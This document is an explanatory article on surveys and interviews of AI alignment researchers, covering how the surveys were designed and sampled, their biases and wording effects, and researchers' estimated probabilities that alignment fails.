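# Surveys of alignment researchers: how hard they think alignment is and which research they find promising

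## What have alignment researchers been asked, and by whom?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Since 2020, a handful of organizations and individuals have surveyed or interviewed alignment researchers, who do technical work on this problem. They asked how likely alignment is to fail, whether the field is making enough progress, and which kinds of research deserve more effort. The largest survey drew about 125 answers. The field is also small. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at about 1,250 in 2025.

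Alignment research divides into agendas, each based on its own theory of how to make AI safe. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internals to find out what computations it performs. Others build evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, mostly by observing its behavior. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research needed to align later ones.

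Concern about existential risk motivates much of the polling. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Possible causes include misaligned AI, war, and deliberate misuse of AI. Many of the questions also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most work.

### Why poll a field about a problem it has not solved?

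*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls the alignment of superintelligent AI an important, unsolved research problem. Surveys show what researchers believe about it, but agreement among them may be weaker evidence than it looks. The paper warns that human researchers share biases, and that separate pieces of research can share assumptions and methods, so their errors can coincide. This warning is about assessing whether an AI system is safe, but it also applies to surveys, because researchers who learned the field from the same few essays do not give fully independent judgments.

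People survey alignment researchers partly to help decide which research to fund. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate technical research areas because funders did not know which would reduce risk most per dollar. They argued that without such a comparison, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and current fashions.

Other surveys were meant to map disagreement. The early accounts of AI catastrophe came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics later proposed different scenarios, mostly in informal blog posts, and by 2020 it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to find out, both to decide which scenarios needed more analysis and to make the full range of views public (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). McLean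 interviewed people for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) because many of their opinions have never been published and exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, tested whether alignment researchers misjudge each other's views in the survey behind *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). It asked them what they believed and then what they thought the community believed. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) tested Bensinger's own 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems. Bensinger quoted the prediction in an online argument in 2021 and then decided to run the survey.

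### Four ways of asking

Bensinger asked for probabilities, including the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems fail to do what their deployers intended. With probabilities, readers can compare two people's answers, or one person's answers in different years. They can also tell a 3% worry from a 30% worry, which they couldn't do with yes-or-no answers.

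A respondent's probability estimate does not measure the risk itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a fair objection to treating the number as a measurement of danger, but it has less force against a survey that reports the number as a belief. A more practical problem is that people interpret the question differently. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% but added that the figure might be nearer 15% on a narrower reading. Many others described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable.

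A question's wording can also include an assumption that some experts reject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers for this reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some of the survey's questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

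A probability may also be conditional, and then it is easy to misread. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of five scenarios was to be the explanation, with a sixth option for anything else. To get from such an answer to the chance of the scenario actually happening, one has to multiply:

P(scenario) = P(scenario, given a catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

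If a researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is 10% likely overall, and that there is a 20% chance it would come through war if it happened, they put the chance of a catastrophe through war at 2%. The survey asked only for the conditional estimate, which is the 20% in this example. As a useful check, it also asked people to rate their confidence in their own estimates from 0 to 6.

Rating agreement with a statement is quick. AE Studio used five-point Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One item read "I expect there will be superintelligent AI in the next five years", and a companion item covered what respondents thought the community as a whole believes. The answers show which way opinion leans and roughly how strongly, and the paired items show where respondents misjudge their colleagues' views. But one person may choose "somewhat agree" for a 55% chance and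 another for an 85% chance.

Estimating how likely a risk is differs from judging whether reducing it should be a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could consistently answer 2% to the first question and "strongly agree" to the second, since even a small risk of extinction may deserve priority.

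Answers in the middle of an agreement scale are also hard to interpret. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion for all sentient beings into AI, polled researchers and forum readers on an 11-point scale. It could not distinguish people who held a balanced view from people who had no idea. In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, CaML told voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence in the position. This made the answers even harder to interpret, because it turned an attitude scale into something like a probability scale. One reader replied that terms such as "post-AGI" were so loose that answers could fall at either end of the scale depending on the definition.

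Ratings of research areas are closer to the decisions funders have to make. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas. For importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. For tractability, they judged whether about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. These ratings rank only the listed areas, and only under those definitions. An agenda that needs ten years will score badly on tractability over two years even if everyone thinks it essential. Respondents also rated only areas they knew, so the survey collected 546 assessments, a little over five per area on average.

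McLean conducted semi-structured interviews, working from a standard list of questions but letting the conversation depart from it. One question asked interviewees to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe, and to say how. They could answer with a full theory of how safety work might succeed, which a five-point scale can't record. They could also reject a question as worded. Several disliked McLean's definition of human-level AI and answered a version they preferred.

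The drawback of interviews is that their answers are hard to count. Not every topic came up with each of McLean's 17 interviewees, and the questions changed gradually as the project went on. If seven interviewees mentioned a view, at least seven held it and thought it worth raising, but the other ten did not necessarily reject it.

### Hardly anyone asks how hard alignment is

*How difficult is AI alignment* states that there is no consensus on how difficult alignment is, and develops a scale of increasing difficulty on which a person could, in principle, place their own view. The surveys mostly ask about difficulty indirectly, through estimates of risk or opinions on whether the field is on track.

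Risk estimates depend on more than how hard researchers think alignment is. Suppose one researcher thinks AGI is 90% likely this century and that, if it is built, alignment has a 20% chance of failing disastrously. Another thinks AGI is only 30% likely but puts the chance of failure in that case at 60%. Both report an 18% risk, but the second thinks alignment is much harder. A researcher may also expect a technical solution to exist but worry that the company building the system will not use it. Some of Bensinger's respondents gave this reason for their estimates.

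Bensinger's other question seems closer to a measure of how hard alignment is. It was about the loss that would result from humanity not doing enough technical safety research, compared with a world that made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. But a low answer could come either from an optimist who thinks present efforts will probably be enough, or from an extreme pessimist who thinks even the enormous effort would probably fail, so that the shortage of research makes little difference. Bensinger foresaw the pessimist's case, which is partly why the survey had two questions.

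AE Studio asked whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, which is different from asking how hard alignment is. A researcher might disagree because they think the problem is very hard, AGI is very near, or too few people are working on a problem of moderate difficulty.

### The main surveys

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop launched AE Studio's survey in April 2024 and wrote it up on May 3 in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The table also includes a survey of people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk.

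| Survey | Who ran it | Data collected | Who could take part | Answers | What respondents gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 scenario survey | Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 135 safety and governance researchers | 75 | Probabilities of five scenarios, given an AI catastrophe |
| 2021 two-question survey | Bensinger | May 3–26, 2021 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Two probabilities of a drastic loss of future value |
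| 2024 interviews | McLean | March 2023 to February 2024 | AI safety experts of McLean's choosing | 17 | Views on what will happen, what to do, and past mistakes |
| 2024 AE Studio survey | AE Studio | Launched April 2024 | Grant-funded alignment researchers, through open calls on two forums | About 125 | Agreement with statements, ratings of agendas, guesses about colleagues, personality scales |
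| 2025 priorities survey | O'Brien and colleagues | December 21, 2024 to March 4, 2025 | 515 researchers in AI reliability and security | 53 | Importance and tractability of 105 research areas |
| 2026 summit survey | Summit organizers | February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, AGI dates, spending priorities |
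| 2026 panel polls | CaML | 2026 | A chosen panel, then readers of online forums | 14 panelists; 1,444 public votes | Agreement with 14 statements (panel) or 15 (public) |

The surveys count different kinds of people as researchers, as the fourth column shows. AE Studio wanted people doing grant-funded alignment work, while the 2020 survey also went to governance researchers and the 2025 survey to specialists in the security of AI systems. The 1,444 public votes in the last row are spread over 15 statements, about 96 each, and one person could vote on all of them, so 1,444 is not the number of voters.

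Several larger surveys cover AI experts in general and serve only as comparisons. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors at leading AI venues. Severin Field's 2025 survey reached 111 AI experts, few of them safety researchers. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* described a survey in which MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

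These surveys do not all define harm the same way. The MIT and Queensland team counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale as catastrophic. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion. Both thresholds are far below existential catastrophe, so percentages from different surveys are not interchangeable.

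### Reading the averages

Suppose eight researchers estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 95%. The mean is the sum divided by eight, or 27%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between 10% and 20%, or 15%. If the highest estimate were 55% instead of 95%, the mean would fall to 22%, but the median would still be 15%. A mean well above the median is usually caused by a few very high answers.

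The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 5% to 40% here. In the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues found that it ran from 5% to 20% for the scenario in which a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world. A wide range indicates disagreement but doesn't show how the answers are distributed. If four researchers answered 5% and four answered 40%, the range would be the same as for the eight above, and the median would be 22.5% even though none of them gave that answer.

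## Who gets asked, who answers, and how does that bias the results?

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the medical registers that pollsters can use to sample doctors. The work requires no license or particular degree, and the people who do it work at AI companies, universities and charities or live on personal grants. Survey organizers therefore have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher in order to build a sampling frame, the list of people from whom the respondents will come.

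Researchers themselves find it unclear who counts as an alignment researcher. Some respondents to AE Studio's 2024 survey complained of ambiguous standards, which they thought might reward good communicators over people who make research progress. For his 2021 survey, Bensinger first planned to poll only technical safety researchers, then added strategy and forecasting researchers on the advice of Rohin Shah, who commented on a draft of the questions.

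It is hard to count the people who were eligible for a survey, even within a single organization. Bensinger's figure of 117 recipients relies on one group's representative, who gave a number from memory, and another's, who thought five to eight people on the list might not belong there. At OpenAI, the invitation went to a Slack channel with 85 members and asked only those who fitted the description to reply. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, guessed how many members fitted it.

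AI researchers in general are easier to list than alignment researchers, because they publish at a few well-known venues. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from a year of publications at six venues and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics.

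### How the organizers found people

Bensinger distributed the survey through contacts. It went directly to the research team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Bensinger worked, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. At OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university-based centers, a representative forwarded it to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. A request from a colleague probably gets more answers than one from a stranger, and this method also gave Bensinger a rough count of recipients. However, independent researchers and those at other universities had almost no chance of receiving the survey.

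AE Studio instead used an open call, posting a link to its survey on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites where many alignment researchers write. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, provided much of the early funding for AI safety. For each completed form, AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organization of the researcher's choice and to send the researcher a report comparing their answers with the field's. Its write-up dates the launch to April 2024, but an update to the recruitment post shows that it had collected enough answers by March 9 to pause the donations. An open call can reach independent researchers whom no organization would list, but nobody knows how many eligible people saw the posts, so the response rate can't be calculated.

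For the 2025 priorities survey, O'Brien and colleagues took the key publications in each of their 105 research areas and invited the first authors and some of the co-authors. They added names from further literature searches and consultations with specialists. They first wrote to 470 people, then to 45 more two months later, after noticing that some categories had few responses. They offered no payment. Authorship is better evidence of expertise than describing oneself as an alignment researcher, but recruiting this way made the pool of invitees depend on the list of areas. Respondents named 16 research directions that the list had missed, and specialists in those directions were less likely to be invited.

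The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security polled their own attendees. CaML surveyed a panel of 14 people it had picked, then opened nearly the same questions to EA Forum readers and advertised that poll on LessWrong and to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. For the 2024 interviews, McLean looked for senior people with a range of opinions and backgrounds, but also for people who were easy to reach.

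| Survey | Route | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 two-question survey (Bensinger) | Contacts inside organizations | About 117 | 44 | About 38% |
| 2024 survey (AE Studio) | Open forum posts | Unknown | About 125 | Unknown |
| 2025 priorities survey (O'Brien and colleagues) | Authors of key papers, plus outreach | 515 | 53 | About 10% |
| 2026 summit survey | Event attendees | Unknown | 59 who agreed to publication | Unknown |
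| 2026 panel polls (CaML) | Hand-picked panel | Unknown | 14 | Unknown |
| Comparison: 2023 survey of AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

### What the silent recipients could change

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who don't. The 2021 survey shows how large it could be. Bensinger's first question asked about the loss from too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. About 22 of the 44 respondents therefore put the risk at 20% or more. About 73 recipients did not answer. If q is the share of those 73 who would also have said 20% or more, then:

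share of all recipients = (22 + 73q) / 117

Based on the survey alone, the share could be anywhere from about 19% (if none of the 73 would have said so) to about 81% (if all of them would have).

Neither extreme is plausible, since each requires all 73 people who didn't answer to agree on a question that evenly split those who did. But smaller differences would also change the result. If a quarter of the 73 would have said 20% or more, the overall share would be 34% rather than half, and if three quarters would have, it would be 66%. By comparison, if Bensinger had picked 44 of the 117 at random and all 44 had answered, the 95% margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points either way.

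A bigger sample does not fix nonresponse bias. Suppose half of the 2,778 AI authors who responded held some view. The margin of error from random sampling would be under two points, but the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8% to 92%, because 85% of them did not answer. The width of this range depends only on the response rate. For O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the same calculation gives about 5% to 95%.

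The 2021 survey offers only thin evidence about which way its results are biased. People who gave high probabilities tended to leave more substantive comments, and Bensinger did not know why. One explanation is that worried researchers cared more about the survey, in which case they may also have been more likely to answer it. Bensinger also checked whether people at MIRI, an organization known for its pessimism, had answered unusually often. They were 17 of the 117 recipients (about 15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (about 19%). Those shares are close, but 17 other respondents named no employer, and an unknown number of them may have worked at MIRI.

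Grace and colleagues checked more thoroughly, using public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average recipient, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Mitchell, who had ignored the invitation, guessed in Scientific American that such surveys attract people with less email to answer, "so more junior people". The low response rate among highly cited people fits that guess, but it probably had only a modest effect on the forecasts, because citation counts had no significant effect on when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task.

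Comparing careers and citations cannot show whether people who answered hold different opinions from people with similar careers who didn't. To limit such differences, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also asked how much respondents had thought about the subject, and only about 10% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought more about these impacts gave a higher median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment (9% compared with 5%), so the headline figure would probably have been higher if the invitation had attracted mainly enthusiasts for the topic.

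An alignment survey can't use the same precaution. Nearly everyone it could sample has thought hard about AI risk, and many chose their career because of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys of AI experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Surveys of alignment researchers instead overrepresent people who are worried, because someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away, or will be easy to control, has little reason to join the field. McLean noted that everyone approached for the interviews already accepted, at least to some degree, that AI poses an existential risk. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't remove this bias, because the selection happens before anyone is invited.

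### Organizations that hardly appear

McLean invited several MIRI staff, but none were available. Many of the 17 interviewees criticized MIRI, so the project recorded complaints about an influential organization without its response. Without MIRI staff, any count of views from these interviews probably underrepresents the more pessimistic end of the field.

In the 2021 survey, nobody named DeepMind as their affiliation, although Bensinger had asked a representative to cover DeepMind. Some of its researchers may have answered without naming their employer, but the survey has no identifiable answers from one of the largest AI laboratories. Neither Google DeepMind nor MIRI is among the two dozen or so organizations that respondents named in AE Studio's 2024 survey, where naming an employer was also optional.

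In the 2025 priorities survey, 43 of the 53 respondents filled in the demographic questions. About half of those were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. O'Brien and colleagues thought that the many machine learning academics may have tilted the results toward subjects popular in that field. They spread invitations about evenly across categories, but responses were uneven, so some areas received very few ratings.

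### Three disputed samples

#### AE Studio's respondents

A reader who gave up partway through AE Studio's survey commented on the results that the form was long, full of compulsory questions, and from a for-profit newcomer that most researchers had probably never heard of. The reader argued that the people who finished it would be those who put a lower value on their time. The reader expected them to be fairly junior, often without full-time positions, and the "org leaders" among them to run small, informal groups.

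AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents were receiving funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also pointed to employers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. As for the value of people's time, a $40 donation for about 15 minutes came to $160 an hour. (Another respondent had timed the form at 30 minutes, which halves the rate, though skipping the optional text questions would have saved much of that.)

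The reply is a good answer to the criticism that respondents were only loosely attached to the field, but a weaker answer to the concern that they were junior. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. A newcomer with a grant and 13 months' experience counts toward both of AE Studio's percentages, and a single respondent from OpenAI is enough to put it on the list of employers.

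Of the 93 researchers who directed a donation, 63 chose AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train people entering the field. This is another hint that the sample was mostly recent entrants, since former trainees could be loyal to these programs. The donors may also just have thought the money would do most good there. But a sample of mostly recent entrants would probably have included more women. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one in AE Studio's sample, while at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 the ratio was four to one among trainees and twelve to one among mentors.

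AE Studio also reported that its main results did not change significantly when it used stricter criteria for who counted as a researcher. This makes it less likely that casual participants drove the results, but stricter criteria can't correct for senior people not taking the survey.

#### The summit's attendees

The argument over the 2026 summit survey was more about the respondents' shared views than their seniority. A critic said the organizers had invited people partly because they held an outlook common in effective altruism and in a few shared offices where safety researchers work. According to the critic, the organizers then pointed attendees to memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The criticism matters most for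 the finding that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go toward the danger of people using AI to seize power, a priority that several of the memos had promoted.

An organizer agreed that the guests leaned toward that outlook, that the agenda and some popular memos emphasized AI-enabled takeovers, and that some people took the survey after reading the memos. But the organizer said that they had soon switched to ranking the memos by attendees' votes, that some of the memos highlighted at first turned out to be less popular, and that many attendees had held views on these questions long before the event. The organizer thought many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but did not have full data.

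Timestamps could settle much of the argument about whether the memos primed respondents. If people who answered before the memos appeared were as keen on the issue as those who answered later, the memos cannot explain the result. The organizers have not published that comparison, and it would not address the criticism about who attended. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the invitations should have covered, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about one influential network, but much weaker evidence about the field. The figures also leave out any attendee who did not agree to publication, which the organizers described as a further source of bias.

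#### CaML's panel

CaML called its panelists "core researchers" in alignment. Howie Lempel, a reader of the results, objected that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or on whether digital minds can suffer. A sixth worked on astronomical suffering, and a seventh was also unusually concerned with suffering. Lempel argued that nobody would say close to half of alignment's core researchers work on such things. Lempel also complained that CaML had mentioned the panel's leanings only in a caveat at the end.

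CaML called the criticism fair and said it would put the warning at the top. It defended its choice of panelists, saying that people who have thought deeply about the subject make a useful anchor for the poll. That doesn't make them a sample of alignment researchers, though it would be a good reason to consult them as specialists. None of the 14 panelists listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

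The panel's makeup probably affected at least one answer. CaML asked whether work on preventing suffering on an enormous scale is more important, at the margin, than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum readers averaged −1.2, the widest gap between the two groups on any question. With only 14 panelists, one person switching from one end of the scale to the other would move the panel's average by 0.7.

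### Sponsors with a stake

Most of these surveys come from organizations with a position in the debate, and their interests can affect which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Relying on such organizations is partly unavoidable, because an outside polling firm might not have known what to ask.

AE Studio works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, and said so in its write-up. When respondents doubted that existing research was enough, it took this as added support for pursuing neglected approaches. When they gave low marks to theoretical work, where it expected most of its own favored approaches to fall, it warned that the ratings showed only what an "idiosyncratic set" of current researchers thought. Each reading is defensible, but the same people gave both sets of answers, so doubts about the sample should apply equally to both results. As precautions,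 AE Studio published the anonymized data with a tool for analyzing them, and had a language model summarize the free-text answers because it had strong opinions about those questions, though it chose the four featured takeaways itself.

CaML asked forum readers whether alignment should promote compassion, CaML's own cause, alongside traits such as honesty and helpfulness, and 89% agreed. CaML described this as broad support for its mission, but the question didn't ask readers to weigh compassion against anything else. Someone who thinks compassion is pleasant but unimportant could agree as readily as someone who would give up other safety work for it. CaML never asked its panel the same question, so the readers' answers can't be compared with a second group's.

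Bensinger had a more personal stake, since the survey tested Bensinger's own prediction. Respondents who had followed the online argument that prompted the survey knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high. Bensinger warned that this might have anchored some answers or made people want to give agreeable ones. Any such bias was not enough to make the prediction come true. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who said they worked at one of the five organizations the prediction covered, 11 (about 58%) saw more than a 10% chance of disaster, well short of the predicted 80%.

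The 2023 survey of AI authors drew similar suspicion. Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism, paid for it, and some AI researchers told Scientific American that the movement's preoccupation with extinction had shaped the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey asked about human extinction without saying how it might happen. Katja Grace, who led the work, answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it, and that her colleagues' opinions varied more than people assumed.

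A funder can't change the replies to a survey emailed to 18,459 people, so the serious part of this complaint is about which questions researchers were asked. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions forecasting AI progress be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Few surveys of alignment researchers would meet a similar standard, because organizations within the field run most of them.

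### What people will put in writing

Respondents may also shade their answers to suit whoever will read them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The pressure to do this depends partly on who can connect a name to an answer. AE Studio and O'Brien and colleagues both collected answers anonymously. Bensinger could see respondents' names but removed them before publishing the data. CaML's panelists answered in private, but CaML published their names, and some readers may try to match the 14 names to the 14 dots on a chart. McLean's write-up quotes interviewees by name. Someone who plans to apply for a job at an AI company or a grant from a safety funder has more reason to be careful when quoted by name than when answering anonymously.

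One likely result is that respondents are reluctant to give extreme numbers. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% might write 80% to avoid sounding like a crank, while one who puts it at 0.1% might write 2% to avoid sounding careless. Such adjustments would make the field look more united than it is. Not everyone makes them, since one of Bensinger's respondents gave 98% and 96% for the two questions and another gave about 2% for both, but there is no way to tell from the data how many others moderated their estimates.

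AE Studio's paired questions offer some evidence against strong conformity. Most of its respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues would. People who wanted to fit in would have moved their own answers toward the view they thought was common. But the survey was anonymous, and guessing a date is less socially risky than giving an opinion about an employer's safety work.

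### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey of AI authors provides the best measurements of framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. This makes the groups alike on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

In one experiment, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take before machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probability that this would happen within each. The 50% point was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the team combined them with equal weight. The published forecast of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

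Another comparison produced a wider gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. Wording may not explain all of it, because only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon.

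Questions about risk had the same problem. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median of 5%. Another estimated the chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI, with a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause apparently made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Alignment surveys often name a cause, as Bensinger's questions did, and that alone may raise their estimates compared with surveys that don't.

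Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a related study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' training in numbers may protect them to some extent. But a respondent who thinks in whole percentages has to report any risk below 1% as either 0% or 1%.

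Bensinger, AE Studio, and O'Brien and colleagues each used a single version of their questions, so nobody can measure how much the wording affected their results. O'Brien and colleagues did test their questions on a small group of experts in December 2024, which helps to catch misunderstandings. CaML added clarifications for its forum readers after its panelists commented on the questions, so some of the difference between the two groups' answers may come from the wording rather than from who answered.

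## How likely do they think failure is, and how far do they disagree?

The median respondent to Bensinger's 2021 survey saw a 20% chance that humanity will lose much of the future's value because of too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the chance of such a loss because AI systems don't pursue what their deployers intend. Individual answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%. The medians in surveys from 2020 and 2026 were 10% and 25%, with a similarly wide spread of answers.

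### The 2021 survey

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* asked two questions about the chance that the future will turn out far less valuable than it might have been. One, called the shortfall question here, asked how likely this is because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The other, the misalignment question, asked how likely it is because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

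"Enough" research meant an effort on the scale of ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. The thought experiment assumes that these researchers are human brains running as software, that they work long before AGI arrives, and that nothing else about the world changes. Respondents to the shortfall question estimated the chance that our future will be drastically worse than the future of that world. Losses that even the ten thousand researchers couldn't prevent don't count, because Bensinger ruled out a comparison with a world that receives a perfect AI from God.

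| | Shortfall question | Misalignment question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | About 30% | About 40% |
| Middle half of the answers | 10% to about 50% | 15% to about 60% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 16 of 43 | 9 of 43 |
| Answers of 50% or more | 11 of 43 | 18 of 43 |

The table leaves out one of the 44 respondents, who gave ranges (10% to 50% for the shortfall question, 10% to 90% for the misalignment question) because single numbers felt too unstable.

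On the shortfall question, 31 people answered 30% or less, 12 answered 48% or more, and nobody answered in between. The mean was about 30%, but only one person's answer was within three points of it.

One reader wondered whether some of the high answers came from people who had misread the questions as conditional and estimated the chance of a drastic loss if research falls short. Someone replied that they knew at least one person in the field who held probabilities that high. The comments support the reply. The respondent who gave 98% and 96% expected "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips", and attributed the remaining difference to a remote chance of salvaging a small part of the future's value. Someone who had misread the questions probably wouldn't have included that detail.

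Other respondents were unsure of their numbers. One had spent about three minutes on the question. Another, who answered 68% and 63%, thought that a few more hours of thinking, or a change of mood, could easily change those answers by tens of percentage points.

### Why one person gives two different numbers

Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability on the misalignment question, nine gave the same probability on both, and five gave a higher one on the shortfall question. Most of the differences were small, and the median respondent's misalignment answer was five points above their shortfall answer. Five people had gaps of 30 points or more, and they account for half of the ten-point difference between the two means.

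If a respondent counts only losses that come from misaligned AI, their two answers should fit together like this:

shortfall answer = misalignment answer × share of those losses that the huge research effort would have prevented

One of the five answered 26% and 66%. By this formula, the ten thousand researchers would prevent about 39% of the disasters that this person expects from misaligned AI. The respondent gave three reasons why the rest would still happen. The builders of powerful AI might implement a solution to alignment badly or not at all. Aligned systems might always be less capable, so that competition pushes everyone toward unaligned ones. Or alignment might be impossible.

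A wide gap between the two answers shows that a respondent doubts that more research beforehand would be enough, but it doesn't show why. This respondent's reasons include both that alignment may be impossible, which would make the technical problem as hard as it could be, and that builders may ignore a good solution, in which case the technical problem may have been fairly easy. Both possibilities widen the gap, so its size doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from people ignoring a solution rather than never finding one.

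Respondents' comments are more informative than the gap between their two answers. One respondent, who answered 20% and then put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at 90%, called technical safety research necessary but not sufficient and thought many more things needed a major effort. Another, who answered 10% and 12%, also worried that people who build AGI might not follow the research's recommendations. The two gave similar reasons for their gaps despite their very different estimates of the risk from misaligned AI.

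The five people with higher shortfall answers counted losses that the formula leaves out. One answered 10% on the shortfall question and 5% on the misalignment question, reasoning that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, including the kind that leads to nuclear war. Another answered 73% and 70%, giving some weight to AI dangers other than misalignment that have technical solutions.

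#### Different readings of the same scenario

Two respondents each put the risk from misalignment at 30% but disagreed about how much of it the ten thousand researchers would remove. One answered 25% on the shortfall question, arguing that a civilization willing to stop and do 200 years of research must also be willing to give up some speed and competitiveness, and that this slack would remove most of the danger. The other answered 15%, imagining that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, who "may or may not actually follow the blueprint". This person's two answers would have been nearly equal if the same researchers had also built the first AGI.

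So ten percentage points of disagreement came from what each person imagined happening after the research was done. A respondent who answered 20% to both questions thought that a world that put tremendous effort into technical safety would probably also put far more into governance and ethics, and was unsure whether to count the benefits of that.

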